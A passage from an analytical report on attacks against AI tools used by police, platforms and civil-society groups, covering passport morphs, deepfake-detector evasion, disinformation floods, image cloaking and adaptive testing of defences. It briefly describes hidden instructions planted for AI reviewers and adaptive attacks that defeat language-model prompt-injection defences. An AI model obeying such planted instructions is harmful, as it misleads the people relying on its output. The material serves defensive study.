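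Leading face-recognition developers' ordinary miss rates have fallen markedly over seven years, but their software's vulnerability to morphs has improved little if at all, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. A likely reason is that a gate has to accept a traveller whose passport photograph is nearly ten years old, and software that allows for that much change will also accept a morph. Ngan hopes that software good enough to tell twins apart would also reject morphs.

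Until then, agencies can use a separate morph detector. One kind examines a single photograph for traces of blending. It can work well on morphs made by a program it was trained on, but often does very poorly on others. The other kind compares the suspect photograph with a trusted one, such as a picture taken at the gate, and performs more consistently. Biometric Update reports that a leading detector of this second kind catches about 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging one in 100 genuine photographs.

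Morphs are probably rare, which makes that false-alarm rate a problem. If 100 of a million travellers carried morphed passports, the detector would catch 72 of them and wrongly flag 9,999 other people, or about 139 for each correct alarm. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, an ongoing comparison of detectors, uses a stricter limit of three false flags per 1,000 photographs. At that limit, the detector would still raise about 3,000 false alarms and would catch fewer morphs. Ngan suggests running detectors in the background for now and investigating the flagged cases afterwards.

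People are not a dependable substitute for automated morph detection. University of Reading's *Man vs Machine* describes a study in which 572 participants, including border guards and document examiners, tried to identify morphs, and calls the results "sobering". Yet in a survey of 20 agencies, reported in Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing*, people had found most of the cases. Border officers can also question travellers and check their routes and other papers, which may explain the difference.

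About half of those agencies had never found a morph, and the rest had found between one and five each, for a total of roughly 50 cases at most. Science Norway's *Manipulated photos enable two people to use the same passport* gives a much larger total of more than 1,000 passports discovered around Europe, but doesn't break it down by country or year. Police in Slovenia alone reported more than 40 cases in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *Morphing attack detection for face biometric spoofs needs more generalization datasets*. A professional service was supplying Slovenian passports to Albanians who wanted to travel to Canada.

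These cases prove that passport offices accepted morphed photographs, but not how many of the travellers then got past a face-recognition gate rather than an officer at a desk. Ngan and Grother consider it most effective to keep morphs out of the system by taking the photograph in front of an official. Some countries, including Germany, already let applicants do this in municipal buildings, though people who live far from an office have to travel.

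### Plates, gunshots and drafted reports

Drivers have obscured, altered and copied number plates to avoid tolls and fines for as long as cameras have been used to issue them. Copied plates are a particular problem because the software reads them correctly and sends the police to the wrong owner. More accurate software can't fix this, so an officer or a second system has to notice that the make or colour of the car in the picture doesn't match the record.

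The Belfer Center report described a hypothetical attack on gunshot detection. The US Justice Department's research arm had funded work on identifying a gun's class and calibre from its sound, and Comiter imagined "smart silencers" that would make one gun sound like another. Such a device would have to work despite echoes and traffic noise, and the shooter may not know where the microphones are. The police would still have bullets, cartridge cases and witnesses.

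Software that drafts police reports transcribes the audio from a body camera and uses a language model to turn it into a narrative. Anything said near the camera can therefore end up in the report, including a suspect's false account or a bystander's remark. When police in Heber City, Utah, tested such software, one draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because the film *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background.

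An officer checking a police report drafted by software from a recording is much more likely to miss a false but plausible sentence about who pushed whom first than an obvious error, especially at the end of a long shift. Someone who knew how the software worked might also say things on the recording to influence the draft, much as authors hid instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. If the police force keeps the recording and the first draft, a court can later check which words came from the software and which from the officer.

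### Breaking into police systems

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025) describes the most serious incident, which did not involve deceiving a model. In 2018, while the FBI was working on the case against the drug trafficker known as El Chapo, someone connected to his cartel told an agent that the cartel had hired a hacker. The hacker watched people entering and leaving the US embassy in Mexico City and picked out an FBI official. He used the official's phone number to obtain call records and location data, then used the city's cameras to follow the official and identify people the official met. The cartel used the information to intimidate and, in some cases, kill potential witnesses and sources.

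This account comes from the FBI and its informant. The public version of the audit is heavily redacted and doesn't explain how the hacker got access to the cameras or whether he used AI to search them. Either way, he could help the cartel by using the cameras as the police did, without making them malfunction. AI would make such access more valuable, because searching a database of faces or number plates is far faster than watching the footage.

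The audit criticised the FBI's response to "ubiquitous technical surveillance", the wider danger that outsiders can combine camera, phone, travel and payment data to expose agents and sources. An internal team set up to find the FBI's weaknesses produced only a general list, which apparently left out many specific weaknesses that the counterintelligence division had already identified. A separate audit of the FBI's information security by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General (2026) found weaknesses in four of ten areas and made 12 recommendations. The FBI also still had vulnerabilities related to three recommendations from earlier audits.

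Plate readers have had more ordinary security flaws, which could let an outsider read their data without fooling the software that reads the plates. In January 2025, the security researcher Matt Brown showed that misconfigured Motorola readers were exposing live video and vehicle records to anyone on the internet. That November, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Flock Safety, which runs a large American plate-reader network, because it did not require police customers to use two-factor authentication.

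MS-ISAC helps state and local governments with cybersecurity. Its *Countering Ubiquitous Technical Surveillance* (2025) extends the FBI audit's concerns to police computers, phones, radios and surveillance devices, and recommends rigorous security standards. Private cameras carry a similar risk. Lawfare reports that Iranian hackers used Israeli home security cameras to improve missile targeting.

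An intruder who can change records could remove a stolen car from the list of wanted vehicles or add an innocent person's car to it, and every plate reader connected to the list would then use the altered version. None of the incidents above involved altering records.

### Too many child-abuse reports

NCMEC's hotline, the CyberTipline, takes reports of child sexual exploitation from companies and the public. NCMEC counted 4,700 reports connected to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Most of the 2025 increase came from Amazon AI Services, whose 1.1 million reports contained no information that investigators could act on.

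The remaining 400,000 or so are still about six times the 2024 total. They include more than 12,000 reports of abuse material that companies found in AI training data, and more than 7,000 about users who generated or possessed AI-made material. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026), the figures count reports, not victims or images, and many reports don't establish what part AI played.

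Much of the work falls on 61 specialist police task forces. The Kansas task force received about 650 tips in 2014 and more than 11,000 in 2025 (Hills, 2026, *Officials plead with Kansas parents to educate kids about internet safety*). North Carolina's tips nearly doubled last year to more than 52,000, according to a Bloomberg investigation relayed in Urgente24's *La IA multiplicó el abuso sexual infantil online*. Reports to NCMEC rose by only about 4% between 2024 and 2025, from 20.5 million to 21.3 million, so growth in the national total can't account for North Carolina's increase.

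Some of the extra work comes from AI-generated images. Bobbi Jo Pazdernik, who oversees such investigations in Minnesota, described several investigators staring at a screen to decide whether a child was real. This can take hours, and the answer determines which case gets urgent attention. If they can't tell, local police may spend weeks on a case before learning that the child doesn't exist.

Companies' automated detection also produces reports that are often of little use to police. Kevin Roughton, who commands North Carolina's team, told Bloomberg that software has reported teenagers' crude insults to one another in online games as sexual solicitation of a minor. A person would see at once that no crime had taken place. In a New Mexico trial over child safety at Meta, investigator Benjamin Zwiebel testified that many of the company's reports were not useful. According to Arab48's *تقارير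 الذكاء الاصطناعي من "ميتا" تربك تحقيقات استغلال الأطفال* (2026), another officer said that thousands of reports a month often lacked the pictures or text needed to proceed. About two-thirds of all reports NCMEC received in 2024 came from Meta. The company says that it has supported the police for years and that the Justice Department has praised its quick cooperation.

A 2024 act widened what companies must report and increased the penalties for failing to do so, and some officers think companies now over-report to be safe. Companies have an incentive to set their thresholds low because they risk a fine if they miss a real case, whereas a useless report mainly takes up police time. NCMEC has no authority to withhold useless reports before they reach the police.

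Automation can also add a legal step. Arab48 reports that investigators may need a warrant to open a file that no person at the company has looked at. Applying for one may take an investigator far longer than the few seconds a company reviewer would have spent on the file.

None of these accounts describes anyone deliberately flooding the hotline. But irrelevant reports do harm whatever the intent, because an offender benefits if the report about him waits behind thousands about teenagers swearing. Reports from anyone trying to slow investigators down would also be hard to distinguish from the irrelevant ones the hotline already receives.

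In November, OpenAI announced a classifier that separates real abuse images from AI-made ones and is free for vetted organisations, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI wants to stop deepfakes from overwhelming child abuse tiplines* (2026). Suppose a task force has 1,000 images, of which 100 show real abuse, and a classifier is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It would put 95 real images and 45 AI-made ones in the urgent pile, so investigators could start with 140 images instead of 1,000. But it would leave five real images among the other 860, which investigators may not open for weeks.

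Those five are the kind of error an offender would want, so offenders would have a reason to attack the classifier. A task force could use the classifier's score to decide which images to open first, but not to close a case. An AI-made image can also have a real victim, because people use AI to sexualise ordinary photographs of real children.

### When the software names the wrong person

Lowering the face-recognition threshold can help police identify disguised suspects, but it also produces more false matches. If a search covers 10 million photographs and each comparison with a stranger has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, it will return ten innocent candidates on average. If the offender isn't in the database, every candidate is innocent.

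In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after software matched an old driving-licence photograph of him to a poor image from a shop's camera. He was innocent and spent about 30 hours in custody. A security contractor had picked him from a set of photographs, but she had seen the thief only in the same video, so her identification added almost nothing to the software's match. Detroit settled his lawsuit in 2024 and agreed not to make arrests based only on a face-recognition result.

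Although Williams's case involved no attacker, it shows that an attacker might need only a false lead that convinces an officer who already trusts the software. Independent evidence, such as the suspect's location at the time of the crime, is a better check than asking another person whether two faces look alike, because the software chose the suspect for his resemblance to the offender.

### Confirmed cases, and the ones nobody would see

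Apart from doctored number plates, the sources on police tools contain no confirmed case of someone deliberately deceiving a police model. The morphed passports come closest, but the reports don't distinguish between cases where they fooled gates and cases where they fooled officers. Most of this evidence concerns faces, so the lack of other confirmed cases is even weaker evidence about gunshot detectors, fabrication tests and drafted reports.

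We would expect a low count even if attacks were fairly common, since successful ones are hard to notice and neither the offender nor an embarrassed force has much reason to publicise them. If 20 people with morphed passports cross one country's borders and each has a 5% chance of being caught, the chance that the country catches none of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The surveyed agencies that reported never finding a morph may have encountered none or missed them all. Ngan and Grother consider the prevalence of morphs unknown and difficult to measure without detection software.

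Agencies could learn more by testing their own systems with known morphs and disguises, or by running a morph detector on old passport applications. Until they do, the absence of recorded attacks is only weak evidence that attacks are rare, and it doesn't indicate whether the tools would resist one.

### Off-the-shelf products and weak local security

Comiter worried that police would buy finished products from private companies and that local forces would protect their data poorly. The evidence partly supports the first worry. NIST found large differences between products sold for the same purpose, and a small force has no laboratory to detect them. One supplier's choices can also expose many customers at once, as plate readers show. But a force doesn't need its own laboratory if it buys only products that NIST has tested and checks that the test resembles its own use.

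The security audits concern the FBI, which is far larger and richer than the forces Comiter had in mind. If the FBI has trouble with security, a county sheriff's office probably does too, though that is an inference. Comiter mostly worried that intruders would steal data to work out how to fool a model. The hacker in Mexico City instead used what he saw through the cameras, so better security would matter even if nobody attacked a police model.

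A police force that bought excellent software and secured every computer it owns could still face the two problems with the most evidence behind them. Morphed passports exist because some offices accept photographs that applicants supply, and the large number of useless reports comes from companies that police do not control.

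## Civil-society systems as targets, and evasion as protection

Civil society is the last of the five areas in the Belfer Center report, and it raises two questions. The first is whether anyone attacks the systems that fact-checkers, human-rights archives, journalists and volunteer projects such as Wikipedia rely on. The second, the one Comiter wrote about, is whether people can protect themselves by evading the AI that a hostile government uses to watch or silence them.

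### Small budgets and open inboxes

A fact-checking organisation invites tips from the public because they are one way it learns which rumours are spreading. This also lets anyone send material to its staff for free, and a team of ten can't hire more people in the week that its tips double. Archives of war-crimes footage have a similar problem, since they depend on material from people they can't always identify.

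Both kinds of group also depend on their reputation. If a fact-checker endorses one forged video, its critics can quote the mistake for years, whereas a platform that passes one carries on as before. Some of those critics are governments, or networks like those Meta caught mass-reporting activists. The EU's diplomatic service, EEAS (2026), counted close to 200 organisations that foreign information campaigns attacked in a year. They included media outlets, NGOs and universities, but also NATO, so the total doesn't show how many were small.

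### Operation Overload

Since at least August 2023, a pro-Russian campaign has been sending fabricated stories to fact-checkers and newsrooms and asking them to check whether the stories are true. *Operation Overload* (Atanasova, Lesplingart and colleagues, 2024) gave the campaign its name, though others call it Matryoshka or Storm-1679.

A fabricated story usually appears first on Russian-language Telegram channels, often as a short video with the stolen logo of a real broadcaster. Pro-Kremlin websites then publish it, and fake accounts on X point newsrooms to it. Next, journalists receive emails from supposedly concerned citizens who ask them to investigate and link to the earlier posts. A journalist who looks the story up finds it in several places and may conclude that it is spreading on its own. The emails arrived from Monday to Friday and stopped over a long holiday weekend in May 2024,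 which suggests that people were sending them as part of a job.

The fake accounts targeted more than 800 organisations. Twenty of them gave the researchers 221 emails, many of them identical. Atanasova and colleagues found 250 articles in which fact-checkers debunked about 50 of the fake stories or news outlets covered the debunking. That is an average of five articles per story, though some stories attracted dozens. If one article on each had been enough, about 200 were unnecessary. The true number was probably lower, because articles in different languages serve different readers.

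The campaign seems to want publicity as well as to waste people's time. When a journalist at the German outlet CORRECTIV answered one of the emails, the sender asked whether the outlet's work could reach as many people as possible. A debunking repeats the false claim to readers who had never heard it, and a verdict such as "partially true" gives the campaign something to quote. Fact-checkers can frustrate both aims by ignoring the emails, but they then risk missing a genuine tip or a fake that spreads widely.

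Fact-checkers in south-eastern Europe learned to do this fairly quickly, according to SEECheck's *Operation Overload in SEE*. Staff at Faktograf, in Croatia, took the first few emails for real inquiries. A fact-checker in Montenegro said the emails wasted time that could have gone on something more useful, although they never disrupted the newsroom as a whole. After organisations compared notes, they recognised the emails by their links, attachments and breathless language, and stopped checking the claims. They still worry that after months of harmless links, one will lead to spyware.

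Sharing information helps because it removes duplicated work. If 20 organisations each spend two hours checking the same fake, they lose 40 hours in total. If one checks it and tells the other 19, who each need five minutes to read the message, the total is a little over three and a half hours. None of the studies of the campaign measured the hours that fact-checkers lost, so the number of articles is the closest available proxy for the damage.

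### Growing volume, little response

The campaign grew after its exposure. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, which summarises the third report in the same series, counts more than 700 emails and nearly 600 fabricated items since September 2024. The fakes used the identities of over 180 people and institutions, and the campaign was using more AI-generated material over time.

Its audience did not grow to match. ISD's *Operation Overload’s underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025) examined about 300 accounts active in the second quarter of 2025 and found no substantial response from real users to the posts still online. Some TikTok accounts had more likes than views, which is usually a sign of bots. X had removed 73% of the sampled posts, up from 20% in the previous quarter, while TikTok and Bluesky had each removed over 90%. The platforms may have investigated harder, or the campaign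 may have become so repetitive that their automated systems recognised it. CheckFirst still judged X's enforcement poor, partly because CheckFirst's report also covers the months when X was removing little.

In 2026 the campaign turned to elections in Germany and the United States. *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (Meyer, 2026) documents 141 videos about German elections between 30 June and 28 August, with false claims about 53 politicians, including accusations of murder and fraud. Bloomberg analysed 130 videos and fake newspaper pages about the US midterms from 10 September to 9 October, according to UA.News' *Researchers uncover inflated views of fakes about US Democrats*. That is about 4.3 items a day, compared with 2.4 in Germany, but different people made the two counts and only the American one includes newspaper pages.

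Some of the American fakes appeared to be very popular. A video with the Mother Jones magazine logo and a fabricated speech by its editor had 155,000 views on X within a day. Mother Jones (2026) reported that the account that posted it had no followers or earlier posts, and that researchers thought the view count was inflated. UA.News describes another video with 155,300 views, two likes and no reposts. Views of such posts could reach 200,000 in the first hour and then almost stop, whereas real audiences tend to arrive and leave more gradually.

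X suspended 80% of the accounts that Bloomberg had identified, but new ones replaced them. Deschide.md's *Operațiunea Matrioșka și armata de boți a lui Putin*, which also relays Bloomberg's analysis, reports that the fakes targeted 29 of the 36 races for governor and that most attracted little attention. After more than three years, the campaign had shown that it could keep producing fakes and get journalists to write about them. There is much less evidence that it changed what voters believed, and view counts couldn't establish that even if they were genuine.

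This makes it hard to decide how much to say about the campaign. ISD recommends reporting on it only if it attracts real users, changes its tactics or leaves patterns in large datasets that would help people detect it. CheckFirst asks journalists not to report isolated fakes without explaining the wider campaign. But a magazine whose editor appears in a forgery has good reason to disown it publicly, even if hardly anyone has seen it.

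Operation Overload mostly attacks people's attention, so it isn't an AI attack in Comiter's sense. The attackers use AI to make the videos. The purchased views may be an exception if they are meant to make X's software recommend the posts to more people, but the posts get very few likes and reposts, so this probably seldom works. If a fact-checker uses software to group similar tips, it should easily handle a flood of identical emails.

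### Tests for fabricated media

Journalists and rights groups rely on AI software to test whether a recording is fake. Developers usually train these detectors on clean files, but a video from a war zone may have passed through several phones and messaging services, each of which compressed it and discarded some of the fine detail that detectors check for traces of manipulation.

*FaceForensics++* (Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2019) measured how compression affects the detection of fake face videos. Its best detector was right about 99% of the time on uncompressed videos and 81% of the time on heavily compressed ones. If half the videos are fake, guessing would be right 50% of the time, so compression removed more than a third of the detector's advantage over guessing.

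Deepfake detectors perform worse on fakes circulating online than on laboratory ones. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra and colleagues (2025) collected suspect videos, recordings and pictures that people had encountered online in 2024, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. They measured each detector's AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real item, so guessing scores 0.5. Compared with earlier tests, the AUC of leading freely available detectors fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. A video detector that had scored 0.96 would drop to 0.48, no better than guessing. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

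No one had designed those fakes to defeat the particular detectors in the test. *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (Carlini and Farid, 2020) tested attacks designed to do that. An attacker with full knowledge of a detector reduced its AUC from 0.95 to 0.0005 with changes too small for a person to see, so that the detector rated nearly every fake as less suspicious than the real pictures. An attack made without access to the detector reduced the AUC to 0.22. These results are from 2020, but other image classifiers have the same underlying weakness. An attacker can also test a forgery privately on any public detector and send it to a newsroom only when it passes.

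WITNESS, a human-rights organisation that trains people to use video as evidence, runs a Deepfakes Rapid Response Force that passes doubtful files from journalists and fact-checkers to forensic specialists. One 2023 case involved two audio clips in which the finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu seemed to accuse his own party of corruption. A political opponent had released the clips, and the minister said they were fakes. The specialists disagreed about the first clip, which was short and noisy, but all considered the second authentic. A newsroom with one automated detector would have had a single score for each clip and no way to tell that the first score was less reliable.

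The case also shows why a false alarm can be as useful to an attacker as a missed fake. Politicians who want to disown a real recording can try several detectors until one labels it fabricated. False alarms can also happen without any attack. In October 2023, a free detector labelled a photograph of a burned body, which the Israeli government had released, as AI-made, and people used the result to dismiss the photograph. Farid examined it and found no sign that AI had produced it.

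WITNESS published guidelines in 2025 for judging detection tools by how useful they are to the people who use them. The criteria include whether a tool works on poor-quality files and less common languages, and whether it explains its result well enough for a journalist to act on. A tool can score high on clean English-language video and still fail on both counts. For now, reporters can find the original uploader, or match a building in the video to a satellite picture, to get evidence that compression can't weaken.

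### Evidence that filters delete

Platforms' own filters have cut off access to human-rights evidence even when nobody attacked the filters. In August 2017, after YouTube started using machine learning to find extremist videos, it removed many videos documenting the war in Syria and closed some of the channels that posted them. It later restored some. Filters that ignore context can't distinguish an execution video posted as propaganda from one an activist posted as evidence against the killers.

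Such videos can matter in court. In 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for a Libyan commander, Mahmoud al-Werfalli, based partly on videos of killings that had appeared on social media.

*Video Unavailable* (Human Rights Watch, 2020) reports that 619 of the 5,396 pieces of online content cited in the organization's own reports, about 11%, were gone. It also cites an estimate from the Syrian Archive, which preserves footage of the war, that 21% of the nearly 1.75 million YouTube videos in its catalogue were no longer online by June 2020. Neither figure isolates the effect of filters, since some people will have deleted their own videos or closed their accounts. Both also leave out videos that a filter blocked at upload, before an investigator could cite them or an archive could copy them. The number of videos blocked this way has probably grown as platforms have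 automated more of their removals.

An attacker could report footage of their own side's crimes as terrorist propaganda to get it removed. The footage would be as hard to recover as footage removed by mistake, and investigators would find it hard to tell the two cases apart.

### Where the evidence of attacks is thin

Archives have started using image recognition to search large collections of video for particular weapons. Someone responsible for an illegal attack would benefit if the software missed the relevant footage, or if a convincing forgery got into the archive and discredited the rest. Both are plausible, but there are no confirmed cases of either.

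Wikipedia is easier to study because its records are public. ClueBot NG, a program that volunteers run on the English edition, scores new edits for vandalism and reverses those above a threshold. Its operators set the threshold so that it wrongly reverses about one good edit in 1,000, and they estimate that at that setting it catches around 40% of vandalism. A vandal can see within minutes whether an edit has survived and can easily try again, which makes the program an attractive target by the measures used earlier for content filters. But evading it gains the vandal little, because it already leaves most vandalism to human editors.

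The most serious known attempts to manipulate Wikipedia have therefore involved people. In 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the encyclopaedia, banned seven users in mainland China and removed the administrator powers of 12 others over fears that the Chinese-language community had been infiltrated. An administrator can restrict who can edit a page or block an opponent, which is far more useful to a manipulator than getting a sentence past a bot.

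Other civil-society groups face similar threats. CIVICUS, a global alliance of such groups, describes governments that infect activists' phones with spyware or send them convincing false messages, which generative AI makes easier to write. An intruder who can read an activist's messages can learn who her sources are without deceiving any AI model she uses. Small groups may also fail to notice attacks on their software, but those with little money for security have better reasons to spend it on protecting phones and passwords.

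### The kidnapper and the Uighur

In the Belfer Center report, Comiter called AI attacks a "dual use" tool. His example was the patterned glasses that had confused face recognition in the laboratory. A kidnapper could wear them at a petrol station to avoid the police, and a Uighur Muslim in Xinjiang, China, could wear them to avoid a government that tracks people for their religion. Comiter compared such attacks to Tor and VPNs, which hide people's online activity from those who monitor the network, and suggested that human-rights organisations should teach people about their benefits.

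Governments' use of these systems has spread since 2019. Iran has used face recognition to identify protesters and women who break its hijab rules, according to CIVICUS, and Russia has used it to stop people who attended earlier protests from joining new ones. A Brazilian monitoring project had counted 535 face-recognition projects in the country by April 2026. Half of the people who answered CIVICUS's survey were concerned about AI surveillance in public places.

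Comiter's moral argument is hard to object to, since few people would say that a Uighur has a duty to be recognisable. His argument is weaker where it assumes that an attack which helps the kidnapper would help the Uighur equally.

The kidnapper has to get past the cameras on one trip, while the Uighur has to get past them every day. Suppose the glasses work 99% of the time and there are ten cameras on a route. If the results are independent, the kidnapper gets past all ten unrecognised about 90% of the time. A Uighur who takes the same route every day for a month passes a camera 300 times, and her chance of never being recognised is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. In practice the results would not be independent, but that doesn't help her much, because a pattern that fails on one camera may fail on all of them.

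The two also face very different opponents. A local police force might have only its cameras and a little time. The authorities in Xinjiang can also stop people at checkpoints and inspect their identity cards and phones, so a person who defeats the cameras has defeated only one of their methods. Conspicuous glasses may also attract an officer who would otherwise ignore her.

The comparison with Tor and VPNs is also too generous. Experts have examined the encryption behind those tools for decades and can state what an eavesdropper would need to break it, but nobody can give a similar assurance about a pattern on a pair of glasses. Comiter described the glasses as "universally successful", but in this research a "universal" pattern usually means one that works for many people or pictures, not one that works against every system. The original tests were also white-box, meaning that the researchers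 had full access to the model, whereas a government doesn't publish its model and the wearer can't test the glasses against it.

### The reversed disclosure problem

Security agencies have long argued about whether to disclose flaws they find in widely used software, so that the manufacturer can fix them and make everyone safer, or to keep them secret for their own use. The debate assumes that few people know about the flaw and that it would be fairly easy to repair.

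Comiter thought AI attacks reversed this, because the models are widely known to be vulnerable but nobody knows how to repair them. The difficult decision will be whether to publish a remedy once someone finds one. Publishing it would protect American companies and police forces from attack, but it would also let an oppressive government repair the systems its citizens have learned to evade. He raised the possibility of keeping the remedy secret but did not settle the question.

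The reversal is only partial. People know that models in general have this weakness, but an attacker still benefits from learning how a particular system works, as PhotoDNA showed once researchers had worked out its design. Researchers have also published partial remedies for years, such as text normalisation, smoothing and retraining. A government that runs a large surveillance system can read those papers and hire people to improve on them.

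Secrecy would also be hard to maintain. A remedy used by thousands of companies would soon be known abroad, but restricting it to a few agencies would leave most of the companies Comiter wanted to protect exposed. Withholding the remedy would harm identifiable people, such as children whose abuse images got past a filter, and would help only if dissidents used an attack that worked.

Comiter gave less attention to the disclosure of the protective attack itself. An evasion tool has to be public for ordinary people to get it, but then the government can get it too and study it for as long as it likes. The history of tools for disguising photographs suggests that this is the more pressing problem.

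### Photographs that were meant to resist recognition

Face-recognition companies have built huge databases from pictures people posted online. According to CIVICUS, law-enforcement agencies in several Latin American and Caribbean countries use one such service, Clearview AI. Image cloaking is meant to spoil these databases. Before a user posts a photograph, software makes small changes to it that friends barely notice but that mislead a face-recognition model if the photograph is later collected.

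*Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known tool. A model that learns from cloaked photographs of a person associates her name with the wrong facial features, so it should fail to recognise her in an ordinary picture. The tool is therefore a poisoning attack by the person in the photographs. In tests, it prevented recognition at least 95% of the time, or 80% if the model was also trained on some uncloaked pictures of her. It succeeded every time against the commercial services tested.

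Cherepanova, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) followed with *LowKey*, which alters a photograph so that its embedding no longer resembles those of the person's other pictures. They reported that it reduced the accuracy of Amazon's and Microsoft's face-recognition services below 1%.

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2022) tested both tools and gave their conclusion in the title, *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. A user can't change a cloaked photograph after a company has copied it, but the company can try every new model on it. To keep protecting the user, the cloak has to defeat every one of those models, including ones that didn't exist when the user applied it.

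The researchers showed that a company could defeat the cloaks without knowing about them, by keeping the pictures until better face-recognition models appeared and then running those on its old collection. A company that did know could use the public tool to cloak its own photographs and train a model to recognise people despite the changes. It could also train a detector to pick out cloaked pictures, which would identify the people who had tried to hide.

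Cloaking therefore lets the company, rather than the person evading it, retry easily. Better cloaks could protect future photographs for a while, but Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that they would not protect pictures already in the database. People had downloaded Fawkes more than 500,000 times when the study appeared, and some of them presumably posted photographs that they would otherwise have kept private. If the cloaks later fail, those users could be worse off than if they had never used the tool.

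The Fawkes team had described a more modest goal of making large-scale recognition so unreliable or expensive that companies would struggle to maintain it. That could still work if enough people cloaked their pictures and companies were slow to update their models. But the benefit would be collective, and an individual activist still wouldn't know whether the police could identify her from last year's holiday photographs.

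A government may not need those photographs, because it usually has pictures from passports and identity cards. A citizen can't cloak a picture that an official takes. Taking passport photographs under supervision keeps morphed images out of passports, but it also gives an oppressive state uncloaked pictures of dissidents.

### Getting past the censors

Evading censorship has worked better than evading identification. *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions* (Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert, 2015) tested software that automatically replaces censored words with homophones, as Chinese activists do. Rewritten posts stayed on Weibo three times as long as the originals, and most of the participants who read them could understand 99% of the posts.

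The method made work for the censors because the substitutes also appear in innocent posts. The researchers estimated that dealing with them would take an extra 15 hours of human labour a day for each censored word. That estimate is now old, and a language model could do some of the reading. The Alibaba study suggests that repeated rewriting can still defeat such models, but it didn't cover political posts, which platforms in China have much stronger reasons to catch.

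Part of the advantage is that people can usually tell whether they have evaded a censor, because a blocked website either opens or doesn't. CIVICUS reports that Egypt inspects internet traffic to block independent news sites and many VPNs. A user whose VPN stops working knows at once that she needs another. Someone who wears patterned glasses past a camera or posts a cloaked photograph gets no such signal, and may not learn that the protection failed until the police arrive.

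A post that evades censorship can still expose its author. Even if it lasts three times as long, it may end up in a record linked to the author's account, and many Chinese services require users to register with a verified phone number. The Weibo experiment measured only how long posts survived and whether people understood them, not whether their authors stayed anonymous.

*We Chat, They Watch* (Knockel, Parsons and colleagues, 2020), a report from the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, found that the messaging service WeChat analysed pictures and documents sent between accounts registered outside China. WeChat didn't block these files, but it used the politically sensitive ones to expand the list of files it blocked for accounts registered in China. A user in Toronto who sent a politically sensitive cartoon to a friend in Vancouver, and saw it arrive, could have concluded that WeChat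 wasn't checking, even though sending it had helped WeChat block the cartoon for accounts registered in China.

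## Defences, audits and legal duties

Normalising text, using DualShield, separating a platform's policy from the post and weighting reports by the sender's record each protect one kind of system. Other measures, starting with how developers test their systems, apply to almost any filter or police tool.

### Why old attacks make weak tests

Developers often test a new defence on a fixed collection of attacks, most of them designed to beat earlier systems. The cookery forum could collect every misspelling of "pineapple" its members have used, add a rule that corrects them all, and announce that it blocks 100% of known attacks, but members would then try something else.

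*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) specifies that an adaptive test begins only once the defence is complete. The developer then gives testers the design, or at least lets them see the defence's decisions. The testers look for what the defence misses and revise their attempts. If the developer fixes a weakness they find, the repaired version needs a new test.

Testers should count an item as a success for the attacker if any of their attacks works on it. Suppose one attack gets half of the test items past a filter and another gets the other half past it. Each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can try both gets everything through.

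Several defences that did well on old attacks have failed adaptive tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) covers 12 defences for language models, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that, on one small model, defences that had stopped most fixed attacks let up to 50% of adaptive ones succeed. In content moderation, Jian and colleagues' simulated attacker more than doubled the miss rate by revising blocked posts.

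Developers can also run an adaptive test badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated 13 published defences whose developers had already tried to test them adaptively. No single strategy would have beaten all 13, and they concluded that testers can't automate the work because each attack has to fit the defence. Few small platforms could afford this manual testing.

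An easier option is to test a defence on some attacks that its developers didn't prepare it for. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) reports that 13.16% of new attacks succeeded against its detector, compared with 15.38% against the best competing method. But attacks that are new to a detector aren't necessarily designed to beat it, so a determined attacker might do considerably better.

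Adaptive tests can overstate how often a defence fails in everyday use, because the testers have time, skill and computing power, while most of the real attackers that Apruzzese and colleagues studied used simple tricks. A 90% success rate in such a test is evidence of what a capable attacker could do, not an estimate of how much prohibited material gets through in practice.

### Layered filters

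Platforms can also add a second filter to catch what the first one misses. If each filter misses 10% of prohibited items and their errors are independent, together they miss only 1%. But the pair still misses 10% if both filters fail on the same items.

Most pairs of filters probably fall somewhere in between. For two filters with the same miss rate, *p*, the share of items that both miss is

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

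where *r* is the correlation between their errors, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are identical. With a miss rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.3, the pair misses 3.7%, nearly four times as much as the independent case would suggest.

Layered filters can miss the same items, because some items are hard for any filter and developers often train their filters on similar data. Attackers make this worse by looking for items that every layer misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found that safeguards for language models did not fail independently even when they worked in quite different ways.

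Layers of defence are less likely to fail together if they use different evidence. For example, recolouring a picture might fool an image classifier, but it doesn't hide that a new account has posted it 500 times. Alecci and colleagues recommend that platforms treat commercial image filters as one layer among several, retest them periodically and send uncertain or high-risk cases for further review by software or people.

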